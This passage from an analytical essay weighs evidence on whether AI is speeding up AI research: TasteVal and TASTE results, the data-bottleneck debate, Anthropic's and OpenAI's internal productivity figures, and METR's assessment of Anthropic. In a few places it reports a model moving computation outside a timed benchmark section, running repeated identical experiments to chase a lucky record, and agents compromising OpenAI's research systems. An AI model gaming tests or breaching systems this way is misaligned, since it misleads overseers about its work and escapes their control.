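*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested this more directly, with agents that chose their own questions and wrote papers about them. Two AI models reviewed five of the papers. Their average marks were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and they rated the papers good enough for a workshop at best. AI reviewers are weak judges of novelty, given how models performed on TASTE, but the low marks fit the rest of the evidence.

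### Why the results are compatible

The models did worse the less feedback they had.

| Test | What people supplied | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A problem and a score | A score for each submission | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts |
| Shadow evaluations | A research question | Experimental results and AI reviews | The original authors rejected both papers |
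| TASTE | Two finished proposals | None | Models agreed with researchers 41 to 60 per cent of the time |

The clearest comparison comes from Opus 4.8, which took part in the first two tests. Its multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84, close to the best human attempts, yet it wrote the two rejected papers. On TasteVal it could tell from a rising score that an approach was working, but in the shadow evaluations it had to decide for itself whether a disappointing result came from a bad idea or a bad experiment, and it gave up on ideas too early.

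The fourth premise therefore describes the models of mid-2026 well, provided that "open-ended" means work without a reliable measure of success. AI does have some research judgement. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, and they have not yet reported results for newer models. But Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and still scored near chance on TASTE, so newer models may not do better at everything.

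Whether the weakness lasts depends largely on whether developers can train it away. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and no program can score a research direction. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might do the scoring, because the reviewers kept rejecting the agents' poor drafts. But all the drafts were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. The TASTE results suggest that today's models cannot yet score well enough.

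### The data argument

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, thinks the problem is much more fundamental than marking. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that even fully automated AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In his view, an AI that improved itself in isolation would keep raising its benchmark scores, but much of the gain would disappear outside the laboratory.

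Reed starts from the claim that AI, like people, gets good at what it practises. Programming was unusually easy to practise because the internet holds vast amounts of code, which is the finished work of programming. For most other jobs, the internet holds only descriptions and advice. For example, a model can write well about a board game's strategy and still play the game badly.

A common reply is that better algorithms will let models learn from far less data, as humans do. Reed answers that this does not help if the relevant data does not exist. Simulation has a similar problem, because an AI that does not understand a task cannot tell whether its simulation is accurate. Some information also does not exist until people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers want a product until someone offers it to them.

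Even when a task can be checked automatically, a solution that passes may not be useful. The SWE-bench benchmark tests whether models can fix faults in real software. According to Reed, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass its automatic tests. A company that trained its models only on those tests could raise their scores without making them more useful to the maintainers.

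Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that data will hold AI back for long. Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out both sides. Davidson points out that humans learn from a tiny fraction of the data AI needs, which proves that much more efficient learning is possible. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about 20 hours. If automated researchers found a learning method that worked across many digital tasks, a small amount of real-world data might be enough to confirm that it worked elsewhere. Davidson also expects that "the market economy will find a way," and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

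Money can buy a lot of data, but some of it takes time to produce. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for AI companies. He told Transformer that some fields have a limited number of top experts to hire. Reed said that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, an AI company would need months of recordings before it could begin learning from them, and its first attempt would probably fail. Davidson's answer is therefore a better argument for progress over several years than for an explosion within one, unless companies collect the data in advance.

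Cunningham and colleagues include data in their model as an input that could limit AI capabilities. They cite some economists who expect a shortage of good data to slow progress, and others who find that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of the same data, in which case a shortage would matter much less.

The data argument is stronger for law or business than for AI research, where a company can produce much of the data itself. Every experiment on its chips gives a real result, and its own researchers can grade the work of its agents. Kirgis and colleagues think their agents misjudged time because they had learned from records of people, who cannot revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Companies could correct that by training on records of agents at work. Teaching a model which research directions succeed would be slower, because a large project may take months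 to succeed or fail and provides only one example.

Transformer reports that Reed thinks the need for data will slow the open-ended part of research too, because research taste and coordinating many projects take real-world experience to learn. That is plausible, but progress on TasteVal shows that at least some research taste can improve very quickly.

### If the loop covers only checkable tasks

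Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI algorithms, from the broad capabilities that most valuable work requires. In their terms, Reed predicts that progress will accelerate only in narrow capabilities. That acceleration might also end early if research slowed for lack of the improvements that AI cannot find.

How serious that shortage would be depends on how much AI progress comes from open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Much of the work is lowering a measurable error at a given cost. The experts in TasteVal mostly combined published methods, and agents have already beaten people at some well-defined research problems, such as using a weaker model to train a stronger one. A company could make a lot of progress this way before it ran out of known methods to combine.

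Choosing experiments better also eases the shortage of chips, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments gets twice as much from the same hardware. If experiments make up at most two thirds of research spending, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise total research effort by a factor of at most about 1.7 (2.3^(2/3)). This assumes that results from small tasks on a single chip carry over to frontier research, which nobody has shown.

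Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the feedback loop. On TasteVal, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently raised the value of experimental compute by about 15 per cent, almost exactly the rise in research effort the loop needs to sustain itself. If AI directed all experiments and companies spent nothing on human researchers, the loop would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions, but if a third of the money still went to people, it would not do so if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Salaries are now about a third of the cost of developing a model, and most research compute goes on experiments, so even on these favourable assumptions the loop would not yet sustain itself.

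If AI did the checkable work, researchers could spend their time on the rest. frmsaul expects this in AI safety, where researchers could concentrate on working out threats, designing new measures and interpreting surprising results. The same would apply to people who make AI more capable. Amdahl's law would limit the gain: if open-ended decisions take up a fifth of all research work, automating everything else could make research at most five times faster. Research could speed up further only if people made those decisions faster or AI learned to make them.

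## What developers' internal figures measure

Outsiders cannot see how much of a company's research AI already does, so most of the public evidence comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about themselves. These figures count lines of code or hours of agents' work, or report employees' estimates of how much faster they have become. None of them measures how fast the models are improving. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as fast. Even if they are right, overall progress could be from 1.7 to 4 times as fast as it would be without AI, depending on how much research relies on labour rather than experiments.

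### Code that Claude writes

Favaro and Clark report that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Alphabet's nearest equivalent figure, that AI generates half of new code, covers all of Google rather than just the researchers at Google DeepMind.

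Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of productivity. If engineers wrote as much by hand as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, Claude's share would be 80 per cent and the company would produce five times as much code. But the share would also be 80 per cent if the total had not changed and engineers spent the time they saved checking Claude's work. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, guessed that even with a 90 per cent share, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that developers at a good company are responsible for what they merge, so such a small gain would imply a steep fall in quality.

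The amount of code is more informative. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 2.5 times as much code per day at the end of 2025 as in 2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second quarter.

The two figures seem inconsistent. If the volume of merged code is eight times that of 2024 and Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 times everything engineers merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did then, and one told colleagues of having written no code for about five months. Favaro and Clark explain that the remainder includes some of Claude's work that their system fails to recognise, and code that other programs generate automatically. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher than 80 per cent, and some of the growth in volume may be code that neither a person nor Claude wrote.

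Counting only merged code excludes a lot of failed work, such as changes that pass automatic tests but that maintainers would reject. At Anthropic, however, Claude also reviews every proposed change, and people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. Favaro and Clark themselves call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### What eight times the code is worth

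Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research an engineer does when merging eight times as much code. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI has sped up nothing else. If coding and other work combine as labour and compute do in Whitfill and Wu's model when σ is 1, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

This result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning (σ = 0.5), Kwa calculates that researchers would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become 23 times as fast. They would then spend only 17 per cent of their time coding, and their overall output would be 2.75 times as high. If code is a good substitute for other work (σ = 2), they would produce that much code if coding were 4.8 times as fast. They would spend 83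 per cent of their time on it, and their overall output would be 2.91 times as high.

The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, which lowers the gain in research output to about twofold.

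Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, and later models do not seem to write much wordier code, yet output per person more than tripled over the next six months.

Some of the new code also does things that nobody would have paid a person to do. METR staff have had AI diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. In a more useful example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. A calculation of time saved would count all four years, but Anthropic had put the work off for a long time, which suggests that it did not consider the fixes worth that much of an engineer's time.

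Kwa settles on about 2.5 times as much research per person, and notes that others at METR disagree.

Studies of other companies suggest that much of the extra activity never reaches users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) follows 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. This is some evidence that quality held up, but developers told to double a number may split the same work into smaller pieces.

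According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would yield only about 1.7 times as much finished work if it shrank in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale. This is only an illustration, because an AI company does not release research in the way other firms release software. But Anthropic has run into similar limits. Favaro and Clark describe a shortage of people to review code and far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

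### Research decisions and Claude as a judge

Anthropic has also tried to measure how well Claude directs research. In September 2026, Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reported a new estimate of how much of this work the company delegates to Claude. The 26 per cent figure depends on what counts as leading. More concretely, Favaro and Clark reported that Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than Anthropic's researchers 64 per cent of the time.

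The test used 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher, using Claude to investigate a problem, took an unproductive direction. Anthropic showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, in 51 per cent of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview in 64 per cent. With 129 cases, the margin of error on each result is about eight or nine percentage points.

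Anthropic had picked moments at which the researcher chose badly. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark report the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and there the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose every research decision belonged to one of these two groups. If a tenth were bad, Claude would do better than the researchers on 24 per cent of all decisions. Claude would win more than half only if over two thirds were bad.

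Many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so 24 per cent is not a reliable estimate either. The footnote does show that the judge was not simply choosing whatever Claude had written, though it may still have some preference for Claude's style. The most useful result is the improvement from one model to the next on the same set of moments, which Favaro and Clark call an early signal that AI is getting better at the judgements research requires.

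Claude also judges its own coding sessions. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rise may show real improvement, but people may also have learned which problems to give Claude. Favaro and Clark warn that changes in the mix of work can move the rate in the short term.

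Timed tests are a more objective measure. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. Timed tests still need supervision, because Mythos Preview sometimes moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed, according to the system card Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic left those attempts out of the score.

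### OpenAI's agents and their compute

OpenAI mostly reports how much its staff use agents. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) puts the work of coding agents in the company's research organisation at 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total had been smaller than the human total. The typical researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher in the top tenth was using over $7,000. At 250 working days a year, that comes to over $150,000 and over $1.75 million.

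An agent-workday is eight hours during which an agent is running, however much it gets done. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure does not show that research is 3.1 times as productive, because one person can run many agents at once. Agents can also spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, as they did in the Athanor project. If OpenAI counts this waiting time, some of its 3.1 workdays may involve very little work.

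OpenAI researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute by then. More experiments do not always mean more knowledge, because a simple count includes repeated runs. While optimising a program, Anthropic's Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on identical code, so that a lucky measurement might set a record.

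The details about what agents do are more informative. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of their output. Researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Posts had also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, apparently without moving elsewhere. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay there, but the number of posts doesn't measure how much faster research became.

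OpenAI's most dramatic figure is a 100-fold rise, in six months, in coding models' share of its research compute. This is less striking than it sounds, because the share cannot have started above 1 per cent. If it started at 0.1 per cent, it would have reached 10 per cent. A share can also rise because other uses fall. OpenAI temporarily cut back reinforcement learning after agents compromised its research systems in July 2026, which would raise coding agents' share of compute even if they did no extra work.

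Researchers' use of agents has clearly grown very fast, however. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates the growth of this use in dollars at API prices, the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Six monthly doublings make a 64-fold increase, close to OpenAI's figure for compute. But both figures measure what OpenAI puts into research, and growth alone does not show how strong the feedback is. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of the feedback depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, which could be large or very small after a 100-fold increase.

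In November 2026, OpenAI extended its reporting to compare the use of agents with the cost of human labour, and added its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These measures are closer to what outsiders need to know, though OpenAI still lists lines of code and the number of experiments as outputs of research.

### How much faster staff think they are

A company can ask its employees how much AI helps them instead of counting their activity. In Anthropic's surveys on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each with fewer than 20 respondents, the median answer was about a twofold gain. In March 2026, 130 members of its research teams estimated their gain from Mythos Preview, and the typical answer was fourfold. By November, informal reports had reached about twelvefold.

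The sharp rise may be real, but the companies have not made clear what people were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings of "uplift". An engineer who says "four times" might mean that this week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, or that losing AI would be as bad as having everyone at the company think, write and talk at a quarter of the speed. The second claim is much stronger, because people choose this week's work partly for how well AI can do it. Both meanings also differ from having four times as many employees, since four people rarely get as much done as one person with four times as long.

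In its poll, Anthropic tried to account for the choice of work by asking about the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway. Even so, Favaro and Clark think the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully. Redwood Research's guess, which it describes as imprecise, was that AI helped Anthropic's staff as much as doing everything about 1.55 times as fast would have.

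METR's randomised trial in early 2025 gives good reason to be cautious about self-reports. Sixteen open-source developers did tasks that METR had randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tasks took them 19 per cent longer with it. The slowdown is out of date, because the models have improved enormously and many of those developers were new to using AI for their work. The gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is still relevant. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed in the same proportion, their reported fourfold gain would be a little under threefold. But nobody knows whether people's errors in judging their speed shrink as they gain experience or grow as AI does more of their work.

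METR ran a further trial in late 2025, but according to Kwa, developers came to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer run a trial to measure its effect. The developers who gain most from AI are likely to be the least willing to work without it, so a trial of those who still agreed to take part would probably underestimate the benefit.

METR has tried two cheaper methods since then. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of its own technical staff's work with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time staff actually spent. The estimated speedup for seven people ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 times. METR treats such figures as an upper limit on the gain in productivity, because people hand AI the tasks it does fastest, including some they would never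 have done by hand.

The other method was a more careful survey, in which METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, about speed and value between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but the display may not matter much to the project.

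If the fourfold estimate at Anthropic was about speed, and the same difference between speed and value applied, the gain in value would be roughly 1.9- to 2.7-fold. Kwa's estimate from lines of code also falls in this range. Because the two estimates start from different data, their agreement makes a gain of about that size in spring 2026 more believable, though both depend on rough assumptions.

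Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the resulting work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

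Surveys can also mislead in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little support for it, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

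Following up individual claims would be more reliable than asking for a general impression. In their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic employees reported that it had made major research contributions on its own. The company investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes Mythos Preview had only carried out a person's plan well. Because Anthropic followed up only claims of success, it could not have found contributions that everyone had overlooked.

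AI can also produce large gains without being able to replace the people who use it. In a later assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model well below its human engineers at AI research and development.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up staff would not show how much faster the models improve, because new models also depend on compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. A day later, in November 2026, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, set out how to convert between the two measures. Her calculation assumes that AI has doubled the overall pace of progress and works out how much it must have sped up researchers.

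AI speeds up researchers' work on algorithms but not the growth of training runs, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. If algorithms normally provide a share s of progress and now improve x times as fast, overall progress is

s × x + (1 − s)

times as fast as before. Setting this equal to 2 gives x = 2.5 when algorithms provide two thirds of progress, and x = 3 when they provide half. Cotra arrives at a similar range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

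If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, research effort is proportional to the square root of labour when compute stays the same. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.

That is only enough to start the faster pace. The uplift then has to keep growing, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. On Cunningham and colleagues' central estimates, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency requires a threefold rise in research effort, so progress 2.5 times as fast would require effort to grow 15.6-fold a year (3^2.5). If compute and staff numbers grew only at their usual pace, and labour counted for half of research effort, the uplift from AI would have to more than double every three months. Cotra allows for several months of faster progress and estimates that Anthropic's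 researchers would now need an uplift of about tenfold, with a wide margin of error.

This is an uplift in the strong sense, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. Cotra notes that it is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that staff report. The match only weakly supports either number, because small changes in the assumptions greatly change the required uplift.

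The most important assumption is how much labour contributes to research effort, so each column of the table uses a different elasticity of research effort to labour. The table shows overall progress as a multiple of its normal rate, assuming that algorithms normally provide two thirds of it. The last row shows the uplift needed to double overall progress, before allowing for easy discoveries running out.

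| Uplift in researchers' labour | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 12-fold | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Uplift needed to double progress | 21-fold | 6-fold | 4-fold |

Redwood Research prefers an elasticity of 0.55 but considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Labour's share of costs, about a third, suggests a value near the low end of that range. At 0.55, a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress takes a 5.3-fold uplift. In the AI Futures Project's model, doubling it takes about an eightfold uplift.

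All these calculations assume that a given percentage increase in labour always helps by the same percentage. If instead σ = 0.5 with equal weights, research effort can at most double on the same compute, so overall progress could be at most 1.67 times as fast, however much labour increases. Doubling the pace of progress would also require AI to choose better experiments.

Anthropic's own conversion of uplift into progress, from April 2026, is much more pessimistic than Cotra's. The system card for Mythos Preview treats the fourfold uplift as plausible but puts overall progress at less than twice the earlier pace. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times as large, or around fortyfold. If algorithms provide two thirds of progress, that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.25, which is lower than Redwood Research considers likely but close to labour's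 share of costs. Redwood Research was very sceptical that a fortyfold uplift would only double the pace of progress, and asked Anthropic to publish the model behind its estimate or let outsiders review it.

The choice between these conversions matters more now that staff report a twelvefold gain. That gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.25, and 2.6 times as fast at Cotra's 0.5. If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, then either the company's conversion was too low or its staff have gained far more than they think, although self-reports usually overstate gains.

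## The outside assessment of Anthropic's research speed

The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled comes from METR, not the company. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR's staff examine its internal records and interview its researchers, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November. No other outsiders have had such close access to the internal evidence. METR attributed most of the faster pace to AI, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

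### What METR saw

METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside Anthropic. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

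Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR, but Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about the split.

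METR states that Anthropic did not pay for the assessment. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work.

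METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

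METR had more independence than in its earlier work for Anthropic. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. It was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although the company removed nothing. METR still depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses, and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

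### How to measure a change of pace

The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To estimate a change of pace, an analyst plots the scores of a company's best models against time, then fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The slope of each line is the points gained per year, and the acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic once estimated the slope for its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 points a year. If progress then became 1.9 times as fast, the new slope would be about 26 points a year.

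METR's main estimate for the period since October 2025 is a ratio of 1.9. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress per year. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

The result also depends on how METR converts benchmark scores into points. Suppose an early model raises the share of tasks solved from 50 to 75 per cent, and a later one raises it from 95 to 99 per cent. The last few tasks are the hardest, so the later step could represent at least as much progress as the earlier one. If task difficulty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the two steps are almost equal. If it follows a logistic distribution, a similar curve with more tasks at the extremes, the later step is worth about 1.5 times as much. METR's estimates of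 the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the spread of difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, competitors may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic has, in which case including them distorts the comparison.

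| Basis of the estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's judgement from all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The judgement in the last row compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most but not all of the METR team agreed with it. It applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score.

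### Why unreleased models change the slope

A company's newest models matter a great deal in such an estimate, because a one-off jump and a lasting change of pace look the same at first. Suppose a company's models have gained 12 points a year and then gain 18 the next year. Progress may have sped up to a lasting 18 points a year, or one new method may have added six points while the underlying rate stayed at 12. Over that year and the one after, the gain would be 36 points in the first case and 30 in the second, so the difference would show in later models' scores.

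Claude Mythos Preview raised this problem in spring 2026. It scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released later, scored only about one point above the line. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and no other change.

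The unreleased models count against that reading because they continue the steeper line. According to Mowshowitz, they also raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for one of its Haiku models. METR's evidence includes the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so unreleased models can be plotted too. If a company starts holding back its best models for longer, an outsider who relies on release dates will underestimate its pace.

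Even if the steeper trend continues, the size of the change will remain partly uncertain. METR notes that Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, in which case its recent progress would be less than twice its normal rate.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that bigger training runs did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a faster pace only if its growth had sped up.

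METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 per cent, though it calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that share would mean AI raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate and other causes supplied the rest.

Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI has contributed to the faster research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

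Experimental compute may deserve much of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips as well, because ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

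If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also increases experimental compute K-fold, progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of that gain and compute for 45 per cent. Tadepalli divides METR's 80 per cent in the same way, attributing 44 points to AI and 36 to compute.

This division assumes that Anthropic could get extra chips without paying more for each one. In practice, it has to outbid other buyers or take chips away from training and customers. If the price rises steeply, the company will add less compute, and AI's share will be larger. For that share to reach 80 per cent, the cost of an extra unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Outsiders also do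 not know how much experimental compute Anthropic added, so Tadepalli's estimate describes what a sensible company would do.

The two percentages partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had less productive researchers and fewer chips, and METR could be right to give AI 80 per cent of the credit. Tadepalli's 44 per cent is closer to what AI would have achieved with a fixed stock of chips, which is the relevant figure for a software-only intelligence explosion.

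Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, expects one, because engineers who write code several times faster still have to wait for chips, power and clean data to test it. But Anthropic keeps buying chips, so METR could be right about the next year and O'Shei about what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

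### What the public has to take on trust

Outsiders can examine the AECI result more easily than anything else in the assessment, because METR published its estimate, its interval and the results of other methods. But they still have to accept Anthropic's scores for models that nobody outside the company has tested.

The other conclusions rely more on redacted evidence. METR based its overall estimate of a doubling partly on measurements it could not publish, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Cotra reports that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for believing AI is causing most of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz says the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too, so a reader cannot judge how closely METR looked for a shortage of experimental compute.

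METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they cannot check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR admits had several plausible interpretations. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes his defence that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to determine by how much.

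That defence is plausible for a description of a new training method but weaker for a percentage or a trend, which would be less useful to competitors trying to copy Anthropic's work. But outsiders cannot know how much of the missing material was of each kind.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

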